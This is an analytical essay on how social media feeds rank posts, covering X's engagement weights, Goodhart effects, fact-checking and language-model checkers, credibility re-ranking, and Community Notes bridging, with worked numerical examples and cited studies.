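The weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, and the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which many people repeated in August when a like had a weight of 0.5, is therefore mistaken. Reports are also much rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score. If the model predicts a 1 in 100,000 chance that a user will report a post, the post's score falls by 0.00234, and an extra third of a percentage point on the chance of a like would make up for it. Rarity may also explain why muting has a larger negative weight than blocking, though blocking seems the harsher judgement.

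Several rules then adjust the sum. In the August code, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, which stops one person from filling the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system starts with a few thousand posts and shows the user 35.

### A true post and a false one

Suppose the system is comparing two posts about a new vaccine, one true and one false. The probabilities here are invented. The model gives each post a 0.001 chance that the user will choose "not interested". It gives the true post a 0.10 chance of a like and the false post, which is more surprising, a 0.12 chance. These two actions contribute:

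true post: (0.708 × 0.10) − (55.72 × 0.001) ≈ 0.015

false post: (0.708 × 0.12) − (55.72 × 0.001) ≈ 0.029

The false post scores almost twice as high as the true one, and the sum has no term for truth. Truth, like any other value, can affect a score of this kind only by changing the behaviour the model predicts. If some users recognise the falsehood and dismiss the post, the model will learn to predict this, and the large weight on "not interested" makes the score very sensitive to that prediction. Raising the false post's predicted chance of dismissal from 0.001 to 0.0013 would cut its score to about 0.013 and put the true post first.

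The same mechanism works against accurate posts that readers dislike. Supporters of a political party may well dismiss an accurate report about its finances, and the formula treats their dismissal the same as that of a hoax. Even a fact-check from Community Notes, through which X users add context to misleading posts, would change this sum only by changing what readers are likely to do.

A weighted sum can also include terms that describe the item itself, regardless of how readers respond to it. A clickbait penalty is one example. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula with another, which subtracts 7 times the probability that an item is low-quality news.

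### Rules that engineers add by hand

X reports in its notes that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. This is a fair description of how the transformer predicts behaviour, but X's engineers still write many rules by hand for the rest of the system.

In November 2026 they added labels for posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. A spam check that uses Grok assigns the labels. If a post has the reply label, the system should leave predicted replies out of its score, so that ending the post with "Agree? Tell me below!" doesn't raise it. The December code looks up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts, but it doesn't include the setting that turns the rule on, so outsiders can't be sure that the rule is in use.

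X has written another rule but left it switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity", presumably because people repost what angers them without liking it. But people also repost appeals for missing children without liking them, and the rule would also penalise a flood warning with 100 likes and 30 reposts. To find out whether the ratio is a good proxy for negativity, somebody would have to read a sample of the posts above the limit and count how many are negative.

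Other terms measure attention. In August, each second the model predicted a user would spend on a post added 0.004 to the score, so 25 more predicted seconds raised the score as much as a 20-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like. By December, X had also added a term for finishing a video, but its weight was still zero.

### What the same behaviour can mean

Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The system records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason for the stop. The user may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it. It may have caught their eye even though they have no preference between the two, or even though they think such videos are a waste of time and would rather have seen the first one or something else entirely. They may have hated it and kept watching anyway, or not watched it at all because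 their spouse started talking.

The economist Amartya Sen made the same objection to his own profession in the 1970s. An observer who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another packet. Sen concluded that learning what people prefer requires other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

More data solves part of the problem. Spouses interrupt more or less at random, so the interruptions average out over thousands of videos, and a user who hates a certain kind of video may eventually block the people who make it. But someone who regrets an evening of watching celebrity gossip and watches more the next evening leaves the same record as someone who loves it. More data will only strengthen the system's correct prediction that this person will keep watching gossip.

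Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what 715 American users of X said they valued with what the feed promoted in September and October 2024. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz’s list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

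Posts from the accounts users followed matched the users' stated values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies hardly did, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the study's senior author, Michael Bernstein, says people engage "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it". Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect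 that when users argue with posts they object to, the system learns to show them more such posts.

They have not tested this explanation causally, and their figures on users' own behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people. X has since replaced the system, although in August 2026 a reply still had ten times the weight of a like. If the explanation is right, people's likes and reposts do contain some evidence of their values, and X used it poorly. Choosing different weights could then bring the feed closer to users' values without new data.

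Ranking systems have plenty of room to get closer to users' values, though it is hard to say how much closer they can get. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* ranked feeds by values that users had chosen and compared the new order with the engagement order. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero on average (0.06), but it ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

### Do preferences justify a recommender?

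Much of the research on recommender systems assumes that they estimate what people prefer and benefit people by providing it. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this justification is flawed. It judges whether people are better off by whether their preferences are satisfied, and takes the system's data as evidence of those preferences. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since overturned.

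The gossip watcher shows that choice can differ from preference, but preference can also differ from welfare. Someone may sincerely want videos about a fake cancer cure because they believe it works, and be worse off for getting them. Khosrowi and Beck call for a theory of which preferences matter for welfare and outline a research programme to develop one. Even a good theory of this kind would leave out much of public benefit, because a post can harm people who never see it.

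There is still a good case for using behavioural signals. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that economists often trust what people do over what they say, because stated preferences may not predict behaviour and people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. Someone who asks for more foreign news and never opens it may be describing who they would like to be. Behaviour also includes deliberate judgements, such as following an author or copying a link to send to a friend. A platform that overrides its users' choices has to substitute someone else's idea of what is good for them. Nearly everyone would prefer Netflix's recommendations to a random selection of films, so the signals must carry some information about what people want.

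Milli and colleagues tested the limits of this defence. In February 2023 they asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, without telling them which was which. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it had selected. Yet experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking was a success by that measure.

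Other studies have found the same gap. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again, which gives even a company that cares only about revenue a reason to look beyond clicks.

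Asking people also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' answers, it was less angry and less partisan, but it may also have shown people more of what they already believed. The defence of behavioural signals gives platforms good reason to keep using them, but they can do so without ignoring users who say they want something else.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart. Part of the effect it describes comes from selection alone, before anyone has reacted to the measure. Suppose the engagement a post gets is its value to readers plus how provocative it is, and that a feed has eight candidates:

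| Post | Value | Provocation | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement is a decent proxy for value here, with a correlation of 0.71. A feed with room for four posts would show E, A, C and B, whose average value is 6, compared with 4 for all eight. A feed with room for only one would show E, whose value of 3 is below that overall average. The more selective a system is, the more its top choices tend to be posts that score highly for some reason other than value. This effect would be smaller if posts differed less in how provocative they are. But a feed that shows 35 posts out of a few thousand is very selective, so a proxy that looks good across all posts may be poor among the few that people see.

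Suppose B's author then notices E's success and rewrites B, raising its provocation from 0 to 10 and lowering its value from 7 to 2. B now has an engagement of 12 and ranks first. This one rewrite lowers the correlation between engagement and value across the eight posts from 0.71 to 0.49.

### What authors learn from the ranking

Authors can learn what a ranking rewards by watching their own numbers, as clickbait publishers did, but publishing the code makes this easier. When Twitter released an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that people could use the information to game the system. Within days of the August 2026 release, Antipov (2026) told Russian readers in the headline *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link was worth 40 times as much as a like. Before the end of the month, Houghton (2026)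 explained to musicians and marketers in *X Opens Algorithm* how video, chains of replies and penalties for links would affect their promotion on X.

The code now includes a check for posts that ask people to copy the link. X may have added it in response to authors who had read about the weight and begun asking for copied links. The timing fits, but nobody seems to have shown that this happened, and X may instead have expected the trick.

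Authors' attempts to rank higher do harm only when raising the measure is easier than providing the value it stands for. In August, X added a bonus for predicted replies between people who follow each other. An author can try to earn it by writing things that friends want to answer, as X presumably hoped, or by picking fights with them. X's labels for reply-bait remove the reward for one easy method, but they don't affect posts that make people furious without asking for a reply.

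Secrecy would slow authors down, but it would also keep critics from spotting a bad weight and ordinary users from learning how to improve their feeds. The Knight Institute pointed out that because the 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, people could improve their own feeds by spending some time marking what they didn't want, and few would have known this without the code.

### Does the system understand the post?

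X's notes describe the transformer as "understanding your engagement history". On a deflationary view, this means only that it finds statistical patterns. Brown compares recommenders to insurers, who charge a 23-year-old man more because other young men have had accidents. A recommender likewise predicts whether a user will watch a video based on whether people with similar histories have watched similar ones. If enough of those people have already reacted to a post, the system can predict the user's reaction well without processing the post's text.

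A new post has no reactions yet, so to predict them a model needs a representation of what distinguishes the post from others, such as its author, topic or tone. X's system represents each post and each user as an embedding, a list of numbers, and places users' embeddings close to those of posts likely to suit them. Such representations can capture traits that nobody deliberately encoded. In 2018 black Netflix users reported that the films it suggested to them often had several black characters, which Brown describes as an unintended result of optimising for engagement. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist.

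Someone who holds the deflationary view can reply that House did the understanding. Brown notes that users can rarely tell why they see something, and that a feed may show a man gay content because of his neighbourhood. A system may also learn categories that people don't use. For example, whether a user has bought a novelty sweater may affect its predictions more than the user's age or gender.

Accuracy poses the same difficulty on both views. Training a model to predict behaviour pushes it to distinguish two posts only if users treat them differently. If people like, share and dismiss a true post and a false one at the same rates, representing the difference does not improve the model's predictions. If they react differently to the false post, the model may come to represent the difference, perhaps through the author's record or the style of the headline, but this will affect the score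 only by changing the predicted likes and dismissals. X's separate classifiers, which sort posts by topic and look for spam and rule-breaking, can identify a post that readers treat like any other, but only if it falls into a category X has chosen.

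## Can factual accuracy be turned into a label?

Factual accuracy looks like the easiest to codify of the values that people want feeds to serve. Professional fact-checkers already judge whether claims are true, and a platform can attach their verdict to a post as a label. The best-known attempt is the fact-checking programme that Facebook, now Meta, started in December 2016. Meta pays outside organisations, including the news agency AFP, to check posts, and its ranking systems show posts that these organisations rate false to fewer people.

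### From a post to a demotion

Fact-checkers first need posts to check. Meta's software suggests some, based partly on users' reports and on comments that express disbelief, and fact-checkers can also choose their own. Meta tells them not to rate opinions, and it exempts politicians' posts from fact-checking.

A post may contain several claims, or none that anyone could check, so someone has to identify the checkable claims before labelling their accuracy. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Another model split the answers into 1,913 single claims, which three professional annotators labelled. All three agreed that 9% of the claims were impossible to verify. An example from their guidelines is the claim that Japan's government "allocates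 a large budget" to scholarships for foreign students. Whether the budget is large depends on the reader's values, but anyone could check a claim that it was 22.2 billion yen.

Next, someone has to gather evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave the annotators up to ten pages per claim, all from 1,397 approved web domains, such as those of ministries, universities and established newspapers. Only two claims had no pages, but for 29% of the claims the pages were not enough to decide whether the claim was accurate. A list of approved sources is itself a codified judgement about whom to trust, and people who distrust ministries and newspapers may reject verdicts based on it.

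The annotators then judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Each verdict applied to a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change. Meta's fact-checkers choose from a longer list of ratings: false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire and true.

All this is slow and expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for roughly nine minutes of work, split between three people. At that price, a platform that checked one claim in each of a million posts a day would spend $7.5 million a day. Platforms therefore apply each verdict to many posts. Meta's software looks for near-copies of a post that fact-checkers have rated false and labels those too. Meta also reduces the reach of accounts and web domains that repeatedly share such posts. Both methods can penalize accurate posts. The software may label a screenshot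 of a hoax with "this is fake" written across it, because the screenshot is a near-copy of the hoax. A website that has published five false stories may also have the only report of a local flood, and fewer people would then see that report.

The last step is demotion, in which Meta cuts the reach of false or altered posts most, and that of partly false posts less. For posts with missing context, it mainly adds a label. People can still find a demoted post if they look for it. If the verdict comes after most people have seen the post, it does little for them.

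In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with its own version of X's Community Notes. It kept the programme in other countries, but in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Fact-checking officially continues during the test, according to Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026). Notes may replace it afterwards. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board Meta set up to review its content decisions has warned that notes are not a sufficient replacement. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram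 posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

Meta objected both to which posts the fact-checkers chose to check and to their verdicts. The choice of posts can make a feed unfair even if every verdict is right. If the verdicts depended mainly on the checker's politics, people who see the same evidence should often disagree.

### How often do people agree on a verdict?

Published figures for agreement vary widely, largely because the studies asked people to do different things. Besides the study by Niwa and colleagues, they include *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which rechecked existing fact-checking benchmarks, and *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026), which labelled social media claims about the climate.

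| Study | What people judged | Which items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niwa and colleagues | Whether a given passage supports or refutes a claim | 50 claims sampled from 1,913 | 94% |
| Seo and colleagues | Whether a model was right to reject the existing label, and whether the item was debatable | 344 of 1,749 items, all of them already in doubt | 52.4% |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | Which disinformation narratives a claim expresses | 958 claims | From 0.80 down to about 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |

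The 94% figure comes from a test in which two new annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passage behind each original verdict. Their labels matched each other and the original for 47 claims. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 84% and 98%. The new annotators did not have to search for evidence or choose between pages that pointed to different verdicts. The result is therefore evidence that people interpret the same passage in the same way, but not that they would have found the same passage.

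Seo and colleagues instead focused on items that there was reason to doubt. They combined 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement, and had four language models label all 1,749 document-statement pairs. Where a model disagreed with the benchmark, three more model judges examined its reasoning, and people reviewed only the 344 items where all three accepted it. Two annotators labelled each of these items and agreed on 52.4% of them. After a second look, the team concluded that 159 items were ambiguous, the benchmark was wrong about 117 and the model was wrong about 68.

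Of the 1,749 items, at least 9% were ambiguous and at least 7% were mislabelled. The true figures could be higher because nobody rechecked 1,405 of the items. The team had also used a model at the start to discard about 42% of the material because the statements were unclear on their own. The remaining ambiguities were mostly mundane. One item depended on knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United, which a quick search would resolve. Others depended on whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a statement that says 1,000, which a shared instruction about rounding would resolve. About 30% of the ambiguous items had vague wording or double meanings, which are harder to remove.

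Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked four annotators which of 27 climate-denial narratives, if any, a claim expressed, rather than whether it was true. Agreement was 0.80 for "sea level rise is exaggerated" and 0.67 for "ice isn't melting", which annotators can recognise from what a claim mentions. It was only 0.24 for the narrative that the climate movement is alarmist or biased, and 0.12 for the one that climate policies are harmful. This statistic can be misleadingly low for rare labels, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the sea-level narrative was about as rare as the one about alarmism. When the same project asked annotators whether scientific abstracts supported or refuted claims, a similar measure of agreement was 0.73.

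Disagreement is a smaller obstacle to codifying factual accuracy than Meta's complaint suggests. People given the same passage mostly reach the same verdict on a factual claim, though they disagree much more about what a writer means. However, annotators who agree may share a bias, and none of these studies compared people with opposing political views.

### Can software do the checking?

Niwa and colleagues also gave the claims to six language models. They scored the models from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the deciding passage. When they had to find it among up to ten pages, the weakest fell to 0.46, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 stayed at about 0.70. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores probably understate what software can now do.

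One of the open models judged 54% of claims to be supported when it saw only the claim, the date and the evidence, but 93% when it also saw the answer the claim came from, even though its instructions were to judge the claim alone. It seems to have treated a fluent answer as evidence that each part was true, and a confidently written post might have the same effect. All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. An average score can hide this because there are more side details than direct answers.

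Better software may not help with some climate claims. In the competition that Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran, systems had most trouble recognising that a study refuted a claim, and one system classified 39% of the refuting abstracts as supporting the claim. A platform that relied on such a system would label some false claims as accurate. The systems did best at refuting claims that climate change does no harm and worst with claims that solutions won't work or that climate science is unreliable. Claims about solutions often depend on economics or on what people ought to do. A claim that climate science is unreliable also casts doubt on the abstracts a system would use to refute it. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest sending such claims to human reviewers, who could at least say that a scientific paper is the wrong kind of evidence for the dispute.

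Errors in the benchmarks also affect which model a platform would buy. After Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones, a small specialist model called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth out of nine.

### From a label to a place in the feed

Suppose that every post has a credibility score. The platform still has to decide how far to move a doubtful post that a user would probably enjoy. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, treat this as a trade-off between two aims: keeping the platform's order and putting credible posts where people will see them. Their method picks the order that minimises

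α × (total places moved) − (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + q₃c₃ + …)

Each q is the chance that the user scrolls to a given position, and each c is the credibility of the post there. The weight α sets the penalty for changing the original order.

Take a feed of three posts, A, B and C, with credibilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. If the user has an 80% chance of reaching the first post and an 80% chance of going on after each one, the q's are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. Three of the six possible orders are worth considering:

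| Order | Total places moved | Expected credibility | Result when α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (original) | 0 | 1.04 | −1.04 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1.16 | −1.08 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 1.21 | −1.05 |

With α at 0.04, the method moves B to the top and leaves C last. Raising α to 0.1 would keep the original order, and lowering it to 0.01 would put A last. Each of the three orders is Pareto optimal, meaning no other order does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. The mathematics does not determine which of them to use, so whoever sets α has to decide how much weight to give credibility.

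The credibility scores have a weaker basis than the formula. Bayiz and colleagues define credibility as the chance that a randomly chosen person would call the post not misleading. They estimate it from votes in X's Community Notes data, counting every vote equally, and add a label from the language model GPT-4o that counts as ten votes. Suppose that 20 people support a note calling a post misleading and 5 reject it. The votes alone give a credibility of 0.2, but if GPT-4o labels the post not misleading, the score rises to 0.43. With 200 votes against 50, the same label would raise it only to 0.23. The score estimates opinion, so a true post that most voters think is misleading gets a low score.

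Bayiz and colleagues tested the model's labels against 1,165 verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that grades claims on six levels from true to "pants on fire". The model gives only two labels, so they had to choose which grades counted as misinformation. If only claims graded below "half true" count, there are 600, and the version of GPT-4o used for the feeds scored 79% on a standard measure of accuracy. But all the models they tried matched PolitiFact best when half-true claims also counted, which would raise the number to 800. PolitiFact's grades can't determine where the cutoff belongs, because the fact-checkers created a middle grade for claims that are neither true nor false.

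They then built 500 artificial feeds for each year from 2021 to 2024, each with 50 posts sorted by number of likes, and re-ranked them. The method came within 7% of the best possible trade-off on both aims, and within 4% for users who look at about five posts. This is a good result for a method that uses only the order of the posts, not the scores behind it, and it means a browser extension could re-rank a feed without the platform's help. But nobody read these feeds, so the experiment can't show whether re-ranking leaves people better informed.

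### When the stories are true

Bayiz and colleagues measure a feed's credibility by adding up the credibility of its posts. A 2024 *Science* study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand gives a reason to distrust that sum. They examined how much Facebook content, including both true and false stories, had lowered Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine.

The study began with two survey experiments, described by VaccineNation, a website about vaccination. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and afterwards how willing they were to be vaccinated. A single debunked story lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The other experiment used the same procedure to test 90 widely shared vaccine articles on 10,122 people, bringing the total to 18,725 participants.

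Separate raters scored the headlines for how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, which political party they favoured and how harmful they made the vaccine seem. Only implied harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but once the researchers took implied harm into account, falsity made no significant difference. Whether the headline came from a mainstream outlet or a low-quality website also made no significant difference.

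The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when the American vaccination campaign was starting. They then combined each prediction with the link's view count. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a report by an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, averaged over Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

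The gap comes from exposure. Flagged links received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. At about 0.037 views per user and 1.5 points per view, they would lower intentions by about 0.056 points, close to the study's estimate. The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but people saw the unflagged sceptical stories hundreds of millions of times. More than 50 million users saw one *Chicago Tribune* article, whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that federal health officials were looking into the cause. It had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined, so its total effect would have been larger even if each view had been only a fifth as persuasive.

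These are modelled effects on people's stated intentions. The participants answered right after reading one headline in a survey, whereas a Facebook user may scroll past a link without reading it, forget it by evening or see ten like it in a week. The model also predicted the effects of thousands of links from experiments on 130. The researchers estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. A change of 2.28 points among 233 million people would be 5.3 million, so they evidently assumed that many people would not act on their intentions. The data left out videos, photos and text posts, so the total effect of Facebook content was probably larger, but nobody knows whether the 46-fold ratio would hold for those posts.

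The ratio also doesn't show that fact-checking was pointless. Facebook was already demoting flagged links, which is one reason so few people saw them. Without labels, the falsehoods might have spread much further.

### What makes a true story misleading?

The *Tribune* headline would pass every test in the fact-checking process, since a doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. But a reader may conclude from it that the vaccine caused the death. If 1% of a group die in an ordinary year, then among 10 million newly vaccinated people with that death rate, about 3,800 would die within two weeks even if the vaccine were harmless. A news site could report each of those deaths accurately, but a feed full of such reports would badly mislead its readers about the vaccine. Accuracy therefore depends partly on which items are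 selected, as diversity does, and not only on whether each item is true.

In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, Watts says that research has almost entirely overlooked the danger of information that is "merely biased". Such information is hard to label because a fact-checker has to compare the story with what readers will infer from it, which the text may not state. The climate annotators had this problem with very short posts. "Jupiter's weather is powered by a giant internal heat source" is true, but with the hashtag #Climate it may hint that the Earth's warming is natural too. The annotators disagreed about whether to label the words or the suspected intention, and the project counted such posts as harmless. But it labelled "Scientists are still working on the final numbers for the projected sea level rise" as an attack on climate science, because the word "final" suggested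 that the science was unsettled.

A platform could measure what readers infer from the *Tribune* story by asking them to estimate the risk of dying from the vaccine before and after reading it. If their estimates move away from the best available figure, the story has misled them, and the platform can establish this without deciding whether they should be vaccinated. This would separate accuracy from benefit better than measuring vaccination intentions does, since intentions depend on people's fears and priorities as well as their beliefs.

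Even so, somebody has to choose which beliefs to ask about. The same story may give readers a wrong idea of how common the doctor's medical condition is, or of how long federal investigations take, but no one would demote it for that. The risk of dying from a vaccine is worth asking about because a mistake about it can lead to deaths. To call the story misleading, a platform must decide which mistakes matter, and that requires a view of what is good for people. A fact-checker can judge a single claim without such a view, but a platform ranking a feed of true stories cannot fully separate accuracy from benefit.

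### The risk of suppressing true reports

Once a platform ranks true stories by their consequences, it has a reason to hide inconvenient ones. In April 2021 American regulators paused the use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women who had received it developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. A system that demoted headlines for implying that a vaccine was harmful would have demoted this news too. Yet patients needed to know the symptoms, and doctors needed to know that the usual treatment for clots could make this kind worse. Early reports of a real danger can look like the story about the doctor, because nobody yet knows whether the deaths are a coincidence.

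Sensible Medicine's *The Misinformation Police Strike Out* objects more broadly to using algorithms to slow the spread of an opponent's ideas, which it distinguishes from debating or rebutting them. It argues that specialists in health misinformation had an easy job before the pandemic, debunking jade eggs and similar nonsense, and were unprepared for questions such as whether to close schools, whether children should wear masks and whether the virus came from a laboratory. The evidence on these questions was incomplete, and reasonable people weighed the costs differently. An official who was sure of the right policy could easily have mistaken a fair criticism for a harmful one.

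This objection is strong against demoting true stories for their predicted effects, but weaker against adding what a story leaves out. A note under the *Tribune* headline could have given the number of people vaccinated and the number of deaths to expect by chance, without changing the report's ranking. A similar note under the Johnson & Johnson story would have included the number of known cases, six among nearly seven million doses, and the symptoms to look for. Choosing which stories get a note still takes judgement, but readers can see a note and dispute it, whereas they can't see a demotion.

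Allen has suggested that platforms prioritise reviewing posts from the people and organisations with the most followers. Fact-checkers would then spend their limited time on the stories with the widest reach, and would have reached the *Tribune* article long before most of the links they flagged.

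## Can agreement between political opponents stand in for accuracy?

Fact-check labels depend on somebody deciding which claims are true, and Meta ended its American programme because its chief executive distrusted the fact-checkers. Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in January 2021, is designed to avoid that decision. Volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so nobody at the company has to rule on whether the note is true.

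Bridging is the general method of favouring items that usual opponents both approve of. Community Notes uses this agreement as a proxy for accuracy. Opponents have different biases, so they are less likely than allies to approve of the same falsehood. Researchers have also proposed bridging for ranking whole feeds.

### How the software finds agreement

Nobody tells the software which side a rater is on. It works this out from the ratings, which it turns into numbers: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then finds the values that best predict those numbers in this formula:

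predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater intercept is higher for people who are generous to every note. The factors are positions on a scale of viewpoints with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval left after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's main scoring model requires a note to have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

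Suppose 80 people on the left, each with a factor of −1, and 20 on the right, each with a factor of 1, rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.2 and nobody is unusually generous or strict. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful and everyone on the right finds it unhelpful. On each side, half find note B helpful and half find it somewhat helpful.

| Note | Average on the left | Average on the right | Average of all 100 | Note factor | Note intercept |
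|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the right, which matches their ratings. A has the higher average, but X would show B. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) point out in *Two Fault Lines* that recommenders use much the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. Recommenders give users items close to their own position, whereas bridging rewards items that people in different positions like.

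The viewpoint scale matched the main political divide among X's users reasonably well in all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied. They analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the scale with independent estimates of users' politics (*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026). In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

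The table leaves out a penalty that lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings that count as no approval, so a note with k real ratings has its underlying intercept multiplied by k / (k + 9). Note B needs 24 ratings to reach 0.55 × 24/33 = 0.40. If a 25th person then rates it somewhat helpful, its score falls to about 0.397 and it no longer qualifies, even though that rating was above the baseline.

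### How accurate are the notes?

The best-known test is a 2024 *JAMA* study of Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines. PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X* reports that the researchers found 657 such notes among 45,783 from the programme's first year under that name. Reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked a random sample of 205. They judged 200 (97.5%) accurate, four partly accurate and one inaccurate. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before discussing their differences, and 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies.

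This is a very good result on a politically heated subject. But about half the notes dealt with side effects and more than a third with conspiracy theories, and medical reviewers can check notes on these topics against a large body of research. The same accuracy might not hold for breaking news. The figure also doesn't show how much the raters contributed. Volunteers willing to write a sourced correction may be right most of the time anyway, so measuring the raters' effect would require a comparison with the notes they rejected.

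Other evidence suggests that good sources do help a note win approval. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that American notes citing professional fact-checkers were more likely than average to be approved, and X showed 21% of them. The rate was 27% for writers on the right and 18% for writers on the left. Raters may find a fact-check more convincing from someone whose side usually distrusts fact-checkers.

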